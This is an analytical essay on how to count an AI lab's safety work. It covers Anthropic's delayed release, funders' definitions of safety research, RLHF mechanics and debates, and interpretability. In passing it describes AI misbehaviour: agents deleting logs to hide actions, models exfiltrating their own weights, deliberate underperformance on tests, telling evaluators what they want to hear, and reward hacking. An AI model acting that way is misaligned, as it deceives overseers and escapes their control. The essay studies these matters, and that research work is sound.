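The Mythos delay lasted about four months. Anthropic had the models in February but gave access only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence until June, when stronger safeguards were ready. Amodei wrote that the delay "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He also said it gave companies time to strengthen their defences, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), a Chinese news report.

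It is less clear how much of the delay was additional. Adepu reports in *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* that OpenAI told investors the real cause was a shortage of compute. If a shortage would have held up the release for three of the four months anyway, only one month was additional. OpenAI competes with Anthropic for investors, so its claim is weak evidence. Marcus suggests a different commercial motive in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, where he describes a familiar routine of "scare, hype, release". On that view, the publicity offset some of the delay's cost. As 凤凰网 points out, Amodei gave no figure for lost revenue or avoided risk, so outsiders can't compare the two.

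The biological safeguards are the closest match on the list to company A's 30 additional people. Amodei says that Anthropic made them strict after worrying results in trials of how much its models could help with biology, and after blocking possible attempts to use the models for weapons. He also says that biologists joke about the safeguards and that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against Anthropic. Since customers complain about the safeguards, customer demand is unlikely to explain them.

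These safeguards also show why cost is a poor measure of commitment. Fable 5's biological filter passes requests it flags as risky to a weaker model, and these sometimes include harmless research. 凤凰网 reports that an update in August reduced such transfers by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. If the filter still catches the same dangerous requests, the update made it less costly to the company and no less safe. Measuring commitment by cost would then wrongly imply that Anthropic had become less committed.

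Support for regulation is harder to judge. Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 when AI regulation was very unpopular. A commentary from Fudan University says that when Amodei describes the company's support for SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, he is also presenting its early compliance to investors as an advantage. A company that already does what a law requires has little to lose when its rivals are forced to do the same.

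Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, an essay on the company's business strategy, takes this suspicion much further. It accepts that Anthropic's concern about safety is sincere, but calls it "the most beautiful coincidence in the world" that the resulting policies are so good for business. For example, Anthropic decided to keep data on all use of Fable 5 for 30 days, even for business customers whose plans had promised no retention. Anthropic says it needs the data to prevent jailbreaks and will not train on it. But usage data is so valuable to AI developers that a company with no safety motive might well have made the same decision. The policy could therefore be sincere and still have no additionality.

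Amodei acknowledges that people could suggest an ulterior motive for every item on his list. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial and doesn't think any of the decisions was a "nefarious scheme". But he thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic's decision in several cases, sometimes in ways the public can't easily see.

Even if all nine choices were fully additional, most of them would hardly affect a safety share. The biological safeguards and the reports use staff time and compute, but refusing a customer, giving away shares or delaying a launch adds nothing to the numerator. Lost revenue stays out of the numerator under the counterfactual criterion, which can only exclude profitable work. A company that made all nine choices could still have a lower safety share than one that made none of them and hired a few more people to build filters.

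## Definitions used by funders, governments and outside graders

Organisations outside the labs have published their own definitions of AI safety work, mostly to decide what to fund or how to grade a company. An analyst who distrusts the labs' definitions might use one of these to calculate the share of a lab's resources that goes to safety, but the result would depend heavily on which definition they chose.

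Two of the definitions come from funders. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation then called Open Philanthropy, ran a call for technical safety research in early 2025. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) gave the budget as roughly $40 million over five months. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, launched a fund called the Alignment Project the same year. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, and the fund's backers include OpenAI and Anthropic.

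*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists research priorities but awards no money. It came out of an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A newer edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), is also available. The 2025 edition builds on the International AI Safety Report, which is backed by 33 governments and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It uses the Report's definition of general-purpose AI as systems that can perform, or adapt to, a wide range of tasks. That definition establishes which AI systems are in scope but doesn't specify which work on them counts as safety work.

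The remaining two definitions come from people who assess companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. The summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index* covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, counted the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published.

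### Which risks and which work

The Alignment Project covers the narrowest range of risks, those from misaligned AI systems. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets applicants two challenges: preventing AI systems from taking actions that endanger collective security, even if they try to, and designing systems that don't try to take such actions.

Open Philanthropy was also mainly worried about misalignment, but its *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide to the 21 research areas in its request for proposals, covers some kinds of misuse. For example, it includes ways to remove a model's knowledge of virology so that it can't help someone build a biological weapon. Delaney and colleagues treat misuse and accidents equally, as long as the risk is large-scale. The Singapore Consensus has the widest scope, since it includes research on how AI affects jobs, misinformation and privacy.

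The definitions also differ on which kinds of work count. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* excludes policy research, and Open Philanthropy directed policy proposals to a separate call. Coefficient Giving says its governance programme is looking only for work likely to have a major bearing on global catastrophic risks.

Delaney and colleagues leave out three related fields: fixing problems in AI systems already in use, technical tools for AI governance, and systemic safety. The Singapore Consensus covers much of what they omit, because it includes monitoring AI systems after release and research on making society more resilient. A team that monitors a released model for dangerous behaviour would count under the Consensus but not in Delaney and colleagues' tally.

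| Definition | Includes | Leaves out | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's call | 21 technical areas, such as interpretability and tests of whether models can hide dangerous behaviour | Policy work | Subject |
| Alignment Project | Work to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions, or from trying to | Risks without a misaligned AI system | Purpose |
| Singapore Consensus | Assessing, developing and controlling general-purpose AI | Policy research, and work that only makes AI more powerful | Purpose and subject |
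| AI Safety Index, research indicator | Published research relevant to extreme risks | Unpublished research, and research on lesser harms | Subject |
| Delaney and colleagues | Published technical research on large-scale misuse and accidents | Fixes after release, technical governance and systemic safety | Subject |

These labels are approximate. UK AISI publishes a long list of research questions, but it also welcomes projects that address its two challenges in other ways, so the purpose matters more than the topic. Open Philanthropy prioritized its listed topics but expected to fund a few projects outside them. It also set conditions within each area, some of which concern effects. For example, anyone proposing to use interpretability for a practical task had to compare it with the best methods that don't look inside the model.

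None of the five uses the team test. This makes sense for a funder, whose applicants mostly don't work in a company's safety department, and for an outside grader, who rarely sees a company's payroll.

### Capability benefits

None of these definitions has a general rule against work that makes AI more capable, so Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice to avoid capabilities externalities is stricter than any of them.

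The Singapore Consensus comes closest to such a rule. It covers research that makes AI more trustworthy "rather than merely more powerful". Because of the word "merely", most dual-use work could qualify. For example, a training method that improves both honesty and reasoning makes a model more trustworthy as well as more powerful.

Open Philanthropy has a narrower condition for research on inputs that make models misbehave. It wants "competent violations", in which a model skilfully pursues a goal that its developer tried to forbid. A project would not qualify if it studied an AI agent that deleted the wrong file because it misread an instruction. It could qualify if the agent deleted a log to hide what it had done, and tried another method when the first one failed. Open Philanthropy excludes ordinary mistakes because it expects them to go away as developers make models more capable.

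This condition excludes work that general progress would make unnecessary, but not work that contributes to general progress. For example, a project on hiding and sabotage could still produce a training method that works better for every purpose.

One of Open Philanthropy's research areas is training models to do more of their reasoning in readable text, where people can check it. Proposals must also go further in this direction than commercial researchers already have reason to go. This additionality requirement excludes work that companies would do anyway, but it allows capability gains. Success is partly a capability gain, because the aim is a model that performs much better on benchmarks when it writes out its reasoning than when it doesn't.

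Elsewhere in the guide, Open Philanthropy welcomes safety research that could also make models more capable. It wants interpretability methods that help testers draw out a model's best performance, including when the model is deliberately underperforming. It says a strong version of these methods could also serve as "capability augmentation" after training, for instance by finding and removing noise in the model. Under the effect test, an auditor would have to weigh that improvement against the safety benefit of more reliable tests.

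UK AISI's two challenges contain no condition about capability. Delaney and colleagues consider capability benefits, but only as one reason a company might do the research. They write in a footnote that "there is no clear boundary between safety and capabilities research".

### Counting the companies' papers

Delaney and colleagues wanted to help other funders avoid duplicating what companies already do. They first read existing research agendas and consulted experts to identify 11 categories of research into "safe AI development". They define this as building AI that probably won't cause large-scale harm, whether through misuse or by accident.

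They then found 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024 that were relevant to safe AI development and either appeared on the website of one of the three companies or had a first author who listed one of the companies as an affiliation. They judged relevance from the title and abstract, and read further if they were unsure.

| Category | What the research does | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
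| Enhancing human feedback | Improves training on human preferences, especially where people struggle to judge outputs | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Turns a model's internal numbers into concepts people can understand | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | Improves a model's worst behaviour on unusual inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | Tests for dangerous capabilities | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | Studies and reduces attempts to gain power | 3 | 4% |
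| Honest AI | Gets models to report their beliefs and reasoning accurately | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | Builds new kinds of system that are safe by construction | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | Makes models worse at dangerous tasks | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Creates small examples of deception and similar faults to test remedies on | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | Reduces risks from AI systems interacting | 0 | 0% |
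| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limits the harm a misaligned model can do | 0 | 0% |

The rule for attributing papers to companies excluded some research regardless of its content. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, another of its AI groups, in April 2023. Delaney and colleagues counted only DeepMind's papers before the merger and the combined group's papers after it. They would normally have excluded a safety paper by a Google Brain researcher in 2022, but could have counted a similar paper by the same person in 2024.

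The zero for multi-agent safety also depends on a borderline decision. Delaney and colleagues excluded DeepMind's published research on how AI agents interact because it was about interactions in general, not specifically about safety. They give a 2023 paper by Agapiou and colleagues as an example. Such papers might have counted under a strict subject test, since the topic is almost the same, but probably not under a purpose test.

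Delaney and colleagues assigned each paper that fitted several categories to the one it fitted best. This keeps the total at 80 but hides the overlap. A paper that uses interpretability to make models more honest could count toward either the 24% for interpretability or the 4% for honesty.

The largest category, with 31 papers on human feedback, is also the most disputed. If an analyst counted these papers as capabilities work, the total would fall from 80 papers to 49, and interpretability's share would rise from 24% to 39%. But the category includes more than ordinary RLHF. It also covers methods such as debate, in which two AI systems criticise each other's arguments in front of a human judge.

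Delaney and colleagues counted each relevant paper whether or not it was good for business, then looked at the companies' incentives separately, whereas the counterfactual criterion considers incentives first. They concluded that companies were unlikely to gain much more incentive to work on model organisms, multi-agent safety or safety by design. That conclusion helps foundations look for gaps, and readers who only want to know what the companies published can still use the full count.

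### RLHF, bias measurement and securing model weights

A frontier lab might call reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), measuring bias and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) safety work. The International AI Safety Report's definition of general-purpose AI doesn't distinguish between them, because a lab would do all three on general-purpose models. The other definitions conflict on which of the three count.

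Delaney and colleagues count research on RLHF as safety work, and note that researchers first developed it for safety although it also makes models more helpful. It probably also fits the Singapore Consensus, where alignment includes modifying AI to meet "intended behaviour, goals, and values". Open Philanthropy treats RLHF mainly as something to study or compare with other methods. It wanted research on how models learn to mislead the people who rate their answers, so a project exposing a weakness in RLHF would have a better chance of funding than one using RLHF to improve an assistant.

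UK AISI is interested in scalable oversight, which it describes as correctly rewarding intended behaviour even when people can't efficiently judge it. Ordinary RLHF doesn't solve that problem because it relies on people being able to judge the answers. The Future of Life Institute's research indicator also mentions scalable oversight, along with interpretability and dangerous-capability evaluations.

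Bias measurement fits most of the definitions less well. Checking whether a model writes weaker job references for women, for example, would probably count as risk assessment in the Singapore Consensus, a category that covers both harmful behaviour and effects on society. It doesn't address either of UK AISI's challenges, and Delaney and colleagues have no category for it. Open Philanthropy's guide mentions bias as a task on which researchers had tried steering a model through its internal features, but measuring bias is not one of the guide's 21 areas.

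The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index in effect uses two definitions of safety. Reviewers consider a Stanford benchmark that includes fairness under "Current Harms", so a fairness team's work could improve the company's overall grade. That work would not count towards the indicator for technical safety research, which covers only extreme risks. Anyone quoting the Index's definition of safety therefore needs to specify whether they mean the whole Index or that one indicator.

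Whether securing model weights counts as safety work can depend on who or what might take them. UK AISI's challenges concern misaligned AI, so stopping a criminal gang from stealing the weights is probably out of scope. But stopping a misaligned model from copying its own weights to an outside server fits the first challenge well, and the same access controls might prevent both. Open Philanthropy's research area on unlearning covers limiting the damage once an attacker has the weights, not preventing the theft.

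Delaney and colleagues classify measures against model theft as technical governance and exclude them. The Singapore Consensus mentions preventing model theft as part of the secure infrastructure that outside auditors need. The Future of Life Institute considers protecting model weights critical but can't grade companies' investment in it, because they rarely disclose that investment. A company could therefore spend heavily on protecting its weights without directly affecting its grade.

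| Definition | RLHF | Bias measurement | Securing model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's call | Mainly as an object of study | No, except as a task for testing other methods | No |
| Alignment Project | Only if it tackles misalignment | No | Only against misaligned AI |
| Singapore Consensus | Probably | Probably | Yes, to support audits |
| AI Safety Index, research indicator | Only as research on extreme risks | No, but fairness affects another part of the grade | Not assessed |
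| Delaney and colleagues | Yes | No | No |

### Using a grant list to audit a company

A list of safety work can help a funder decide where its next grant would do the most good but mislead an auditor who wants to know how a company used its resources.

Open Philanthropy said its choice of topics was biased towards areas its grant evaluators knew and was not a list of the objectively most important research. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* describes a deliberate focus on areas that the AI safety community underrates. Both are sensible ways to choose grants, but neither gives an auditor a reason to exclude a project, because a company's work on a well-known and well-funded safety problem is still safety work.

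Suppose a lab has 50 people working on a neglected problem, and a funder adds that problem to its list of safety topics. Other labs then take it up, so the funder drops the topic and moves its money elsewhere. An auditor who relied on the funder's current list would stop counting the first lab's 50 people as safety staff, even though their work had not changed and had helped make the topic popular.

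Open Philanthropy's condition that work go beyond commercial research is even less suitable for an audit. As with other tests of additionality, the baseline rises as companies do more of the work, so an auditor would exclude more of it.

Funders also have to consider who can do the research. For example, Delaney and colleagues suggest that interpretability may suit academics because it doesn't require the largest models. By the same reasoning, a funder of university researchers might leave experiments that need a frontier lab's chips off its list of safety work. An auditor using that list would miss those experiments, which could be among a lab's most valuable safety work.

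A funder also has less to classify than an auditor does. Open Philanthropy's applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, and its staff could ask them to explain how a project addressed the risks that concerned the funder. A vague definition of safety work is tolerable there because staff can discuss the hard cases and need only choose the proposals they like best. An auditor has to classify every hour of a lab's compute, including hours that nobody described as safety work.

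The AI Safety Index has a different limitation because it is designed to grade companies' practices. Reviewers grade each company in six domains, and the overall score is the average of the domain scores. A one-point rise in a company's existential safety score would therefore raise its overall score by only a sixth of a point. Technical safety research is one of four indicators in the existential safety domain and has no fixed weight. That indicator also tracks what companies publish, so a large secret research programme would earn little credit.

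An auditor could still borrow these lists' topics, which experts have already discussed at length. The auditor would have to drop the conditions about neglect, publication and who is best placed to do the work, and add an explicit rule for projects that fit a safety topic but mainly improve the product.

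## Whether training on human feedback is safety work

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people prefer. Researchers who were worried about the long-term safety of AI did much of the early work on it, and companies then used it to turn language models into popular products. A lab could reasonably call its RLHF work safety, product development or both.

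### How RLHF works

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, a text predictor, into an assistant called InstructGPT. Before training on human feedback, OpenAI used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to imitate good answers that contractors had written to prompts such as a request for a short story.

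The first step was to collect comparisons. A contractor ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36.

The second step was to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and produces a number called the reward. Training adjusts the reward model until the answers people preferred tend to get higher numbers. For each pair, the training tries to reduce this loss:

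*loss = −ln σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)*

Here *r₁* is the reward for the answer the contractor preferred and *r₂* is the reward for the other one. The function σ turns the difference into a predicted probability that a person would prefer the first answer.

Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a carpet, and the contractor prefers a short, correct answer to a rambling one. If the reward model gives the short answer 1.5 and the rambling one 0.5, the difference is 1, the predicted probability that the contractor prefers the short answer is 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If the rewards are reversed, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31, so training makes a larger correction. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding 10 to every reward would not change the probability or the loss.

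In the third step, the assistant writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The aim is to maximise the average of

*r(x, y) − β ln[π(y | x) ÷ π₀(y | x)]*

where *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer, *π* is the probability that the assistant now gives that answer, and *π₀* is the probability that it would have done so before this step. The second term is a penalty for drifting from the starting point, and *β* sets its size. If an answer has a reward of 1.5 and has become 20 times as likely as it was, then ln 20 is about 3. With a *β* of 0.1, the penalty is 0.3 and the net score is 1.2.

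The penalty is there because the reward model only estimates what people like, and it gives some bad answers high rewards. Paul Christiano has described a model that OpenAI researchers rewarded for positive-sounding text. The model ended up steering every prompt towards a description of a wedding party.

Neither formula has a term for safety. The reward model learns to predict whatever responses the contractors prefer, and the assistant learns to produce them. The same code could train a model to be more careful about medical advice or to write funnier birthday poems.

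### From backflips to ChatGPT

Researchers had trained AI systems on human ratings before 2017, mostly on much simpler tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better one, usually in three to five seconds. The researchers needed feedback on less than 1% of what the system did. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to define in a formula.

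The team came from OpenAI and DeepMind and included Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI. They gave two reasons for the work in their introduction. Learning from people would let reinforcement learning tackle tasks with goals that are hard to specify, which would greatly expand its impact. It would also help with the worry that AI systems might pursue objectives that differ from human values. An auditor using the purpose test would therefore find both a capabilities reason and a safety reason.

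Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT on human feedback. In their tests, people preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time when the two models were the same size. They also preferred InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model) to GPT-3 with 175 billion.

The safety results were less consistent. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA. On tasks such as summarising a text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It was no less biased than GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but this advantage disappeared without that request. It was much more toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for toxic text.

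This pattern makes sense because a model that gets better at following instructions also gets better at following bad ones. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness during training, and they considered the model's obedience to harmful requests perhaps its greatest limitation.

OpenAI's alignment team carried out the project, so all of it passes the team test. Ouyang and colleagues noted that companies commonly fine-tune models on human data to suit a particular use, and said their own aim was to advance the alignment of general-purpose models. But they also argued on commercial grounds that, for the tasks their customers wanted done, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training a larger model. Training the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3 (one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations per second).

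OpenAI's InstructGPT project looks much smaller when measured in compute than in money. *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) called RLHF the company's main technique for aligning the language models it had released, and said that fine-tuning InstructGPT took less than 2% of GPT-3's pretraining compute and about 20,000 hours of human feedback. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, one of the project's two leaders, roughly guessed that its total cost, including researchers' time and the management of contractors, was 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop.

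In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot it had also trained with RLHF. By January 2023, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users.

### Post-training in 2026

RLHF is now one part of post-training, and developers leave it out for some models. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, describes preference tuning as good at shaping a model's taste but poor at making it correct. Developers who want a model to reason or act as an agent often skip preference tuning and go straight to reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. A program then assigns the reward, for example by running tests on the model's code or comparing its answer to a maths problem with the known solution.

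| Kind of post-training | What the model learns from | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers | Answers in the right form |
| RLHF | A reward model fitted to people's choices | Answers that people like |
| Training on written principles | Another model's judgement of whether an answer follows the principles | Behaviour that fits the principles |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Automatic checks | More correct answers |
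| Refusal training | Examples of refusals, or scores from a model that detects harmful content | Fewer harmful answers |

*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains why Mellum 2's developers did not use a separate reward model. They did not need one because every prompt in their reinforcement learning data had a clear automatic check, and a reward model could have added errors of its own.

Even RLHF can now involve few people. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, has an RLHF stage that uses the prompts from a public collection of human preferences but not the preferences themselves. An existing reward model produces all the rewards. Someone counting hours of human feedback would find hardly any at this stage, although it still uses compute.

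Written principles also reduce the need for human comparisons, because a model can judge which of two answers fits them better. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists such judgements as preference data, along with notes that an answer has broken a safety rule. It describes RLHF in commercial products as a continuing process in which developers revise the reward model, the test prompts and the safety policies. A lab that tried to record its safety work separately would have to divide this process into safety work and other work.

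Companies' descriptions of post-training don't offer a natural place to separate safety work from other work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says post-training as a whole has a single aim, to produce an assistant that acts on the values in Claude's constitution, the company's written account of how Claude should behave. Read literally, this would count all of Claude's post-training as alignment work, including any practice at writing code. *JT-SAFE-V2* (2026) says post-training is meant both to fit the model to human preferences and safety requirements and to activate capabilities it learned in pretraining. The second description is more useful to an auditor because it identifies both aims, but it doesn't say how much of the compute went to each.

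### Christiano's defence and the $10 billion reply

Christiano has defended his work on RLHF between 2017 and 2020 against people who think it did more to speed up AI than to make it safe. His case has three main premises:

1. Researchers needed RLHF before they could work on harder alignment problems.
2. RLHF mattered little to companies' revenue at the time.
3. Companies would have adopted it anyway once it became commercially important.

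He gives two reasons for the first premise. The first is that more ambitious proposals, such as debate between AI systems, also train models on expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers he spoke to thought this was impractical, so someone had to show that the simple version worked. The second is that researchers could then study how it failed in real systems. OpenAI's 2022 plan fits this reasoning, since OpenAI called RLHF a core building block for later methods but did not expect it to be enough for artificial general intelligence.

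Christiano supports the second premise by saying that imitating good answers works nearly as well as RLHF, and that developers had other ways to fix obvious problems. He made a wild guess that all his work at OpenAI in those years, including some on training early language models, made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner.

The third premise is awkward for Christiano because it also reduces the credit he can claim. A critic pointed out that if companies were going to develop RLHF anyway, safety researchers achieved nothing by developing it first. Christiano replied that doing it early still mattered because it let people start on the next problem sooner. That is fair, but any commercial benefits also came sooner. To decide whether the work was good on balance, we would have to compare the value of a head start for alignment research with the harm from one for the industry.

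ChatGPT made the second premise much harder to defend. In a comment on Christiano's argument, one critic said RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and had the same effect as about $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities. He attributed most of this to RLHF.

Christiano first called the figure unreasonable. The critic was thinking of total AI investment of $200–500 billion in 2023, which made $10 billion an increase of 2–5%. Christiano said he could probably accept an effect of that size from ChatGPT, but he still disagreed about how much of it came from RLHF. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a conversational product that anyone could easily try, at a time when the public did not know how good language models had become. He thought a model trained on examples of good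 conversations would have had much the same effect.

The critic doubted that examples alone could stop a chatbot from saying embarrassing things. He pointed to Sydney, the hostile chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023. Some observers believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. But Sydney also repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not, so Microsoft may have trained it badly.

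InstructGPT provides better evidence, and it partly supports both of them. Contractors preferred the model trained only on examples over GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt, and they preferred the model with RLHF over both. So RLHF improved the product, but training on examples had already achieved some of the gain. The contractors rated individual answers, and those ratings don't show how many people would have signed up for a slightly worse chatbot.

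The two also made different guesses about how much ChatGPT's release sped up the arrival of powerful AI. Christiano thought powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later without the release. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks and credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, or at least four to eight weeks. If RLHF was responsible for only a tenth of Christiano's smaller figure, the speedup from RLHF was between one and three days. Nobody has a good way to choose between these numbers.

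An auditor might not need to choose. The $10 billion was mostly other companies' money, spent after OpenAI had done the research. It would not appear in OpenAI's accounts, or in a comparison of one model's scores before and after RLHF. The spending matters a great deal in judging whether the research was a good idea, but the research could have been real safety work even if it turned out to be a mistake.

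### The negative alignment tax

Some people think it is good when an alignment method also improves the product. An alignment tax is any disadvantage of making an AI system aligned, such as worse performance, a bigger budget or a later release. Ouyang and colleagues used the term when RLHF made InstructGPT worse at some standard reading and translation tests. They recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary text prediction into the training.

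*The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that researchers should look for methods that make a system both safer and more capable. Companies have such strong reasons to build more powerful AI that they will do so whatever safety researchers want. They may neglect a safety method that reduces performance, but they will adopt one that improves it, even if they don't care about safety. The essay's main example is RLHF, which made models less toxic and more useful, and which all the leading labs adopted. Anthropic reported in 2022 that its alignment training made large models more capable, although models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters lost some ability.

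The essay cites a survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70% disagreed with the statement that nobody should do alignment research if it might also advance capabilities. *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI* later made a similar case to policymakers and investors, describing alignment research as a likely source of competitive advantage.

A commenter on the first essay objected that RLHF combines two goals, since contractors reward answers for being helpful and for being harmless. If a company told them to reward only helpfulness, the model would probably be at least as capable, and some customers would like it more because it refused less. On this view, the harmlessness training still has a downside, but the gains from the helpfulness training hide it.

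The essay's defenders replied that RLHF accounts for much of the difference between GPT-4 and its base version, a difference far greater than a few refusals. This is probably true, but it only shows that RLHF as a whole is profitable. InstructGPT supports the objection, since training that put helpfulness first made it far more popular than GPT-3.

Another commenter pointed out that alignment work could make today's AI more useful on average while a safe version of a very powerful future AI remained harder to build than a dangerous one. A company in a hurry would then still be tempted to build the dangerous one.

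Even someone who welcomes a negative alignment tax needs to separate safety work from other useful work. *Alignment and capabilities* notes that if "capabilities" means anything that makes AI more useful, then all alignment research is capabilities research, but makes up only a very small part of it. Faster chips and better optimisation algorithms make AI more useful without making it more aligned. So customer benefit alone is not a reason for a lab to count a project as safety work or for an auditor to exclude it.

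### Dividing up post-training

Christiano does not think studying or improving RLHF is automatically alignment research. He wants a reason to believe a project will help with an important failure, such as a model that has information but leaves it out of its output to users. His view suggests dividing RLHF work by the problem it addresses.

Research on the failures of human feedback has the best claim to be safety work. OpenAI warned in 2022 that models might learn to tell evaluators what they want to hear instead of the truth. Something similar had already happened with a simulated robot hand. It was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. This research may also produce better assistants, but the failure it studies could become dangerous as AI systems take on work that people can't easily check.

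Routine preference tuning for products has a much weaker claim to being safety work. A team that uses comparisons to make answers shorter or friendlier is doing product development, even if it uses the same algorithm as the alignment team. In some cases, an auditor could defend either label. For example, a chatbot that invents fewer facts is better for customers and also safer for a patient who asks it about a drug.

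Refusal training is more clearly about preventing harm, although it also protects the company's reputation, and labs would do some of it without a safety motive. The main difficulty is measuring how much compute it uses. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which one model scores answers for safety and refusals, while a simple check for the right answer scores maths problems. If a lab trains on both kinds of prompt in one run, it may record only the total compute.

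Suppose half the prompts in such a run are about safety and half are maths. An average safety answer is 200 tokens (short pieces of text) long, and an average maths solution is 3,800. Safety then accounts for 50% of the prompts but only 5% of the text that the model generates. Since generating text takes a lot of the compute, 5% is probably more accurate, but a lab that wanted a higher safety share could report 50% and explain that it had counted prompts.

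A lab could also measure what safety training adds. Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" version of Claude Opus 5, without safeguards, in some tests. If a lab knew the cost of training each version, it could count the difference as safety work. This would exclude most routine preference tuning, because a helpful-only model needs that too. It would also miss any safety training that the two versions share, such as honesty training.

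Whether to count post-training as safety work can easily matter more than everything else in the numerator. For example, a lab might use 100,000 chip-hours on research and development in a week, including 4,000 on safety research unrelated to post-training and 30,000 on post-training.

| What the lab adds to its other safety work | Chip-hours added | Safety share so far |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 4% |
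| Research on failures of human feedback | 1,000 | 5% |
| Refusal training | 2,000 | 7% |
| Routine preference tuning | 7,000 | 14% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 20,000 | 34% |

The last row is hard to justify, since training a model to solve more maths problems is ordinary capabilities work. But a lab that counted all its post-training as alignment in its accounts would report 34%, while one that counted only research on the failures of human feedback would report 5% for the same week.

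## Interpretability, oversight research and scaling studies

Post-training is hard to classify because one process serves two aims, while published research is hard to classify because other people can use a finding for purposes its authors didn't intend. For example, a safety team may work out how a language model recalls a name from earlier in a text, and engineers elsewhere may use that finding to build a cheaper model.

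### From induction heads to Kimi K3

Most language models are transformers, which rely on attention. Attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. In 2022, Anthropic researchers described transformer components that they called induction heads. If a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, an induction head attends to the word that followed the first "Ada" and makes "Lovelace" more likely. These heads form during training, and *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) notes that the model's ability to learn from its prompt suddenly improves at the same time.

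Later that year, *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used this work to design an alternative to attention. The paper started from state space models, which read a text in order and keep a running summary of fixed size. These models need little compute for long texts but were worse than transformers at language. To find out why, the researchers tested small models on two puzzles. In the induction-head puzzle, a model has to recall which token followed a special marker. In associative recall, it sees pairs such as "a 2, c 4, b 3" and has to give the number paired with "a".

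| Two-layer model | Induction-head puzzle | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5% | 25% |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78% |
| S4D | 35.6% | 86% |
| H3 (the new design) | 100% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100% | 100% |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older state space models could not reliably remember what came after a particular event or compare tokens far apart. They built H3 to do both:

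*output = Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)*

*Q*, *K* and *V* are three versions of the input, and ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry. The shift part stores the last few tokens, and the diagonal part can store information until the end of the text. When "2" follows "a", the inner multiplication passes the "2" into long-term memory, and the outer multiplication retrieves it when "a" appears again.

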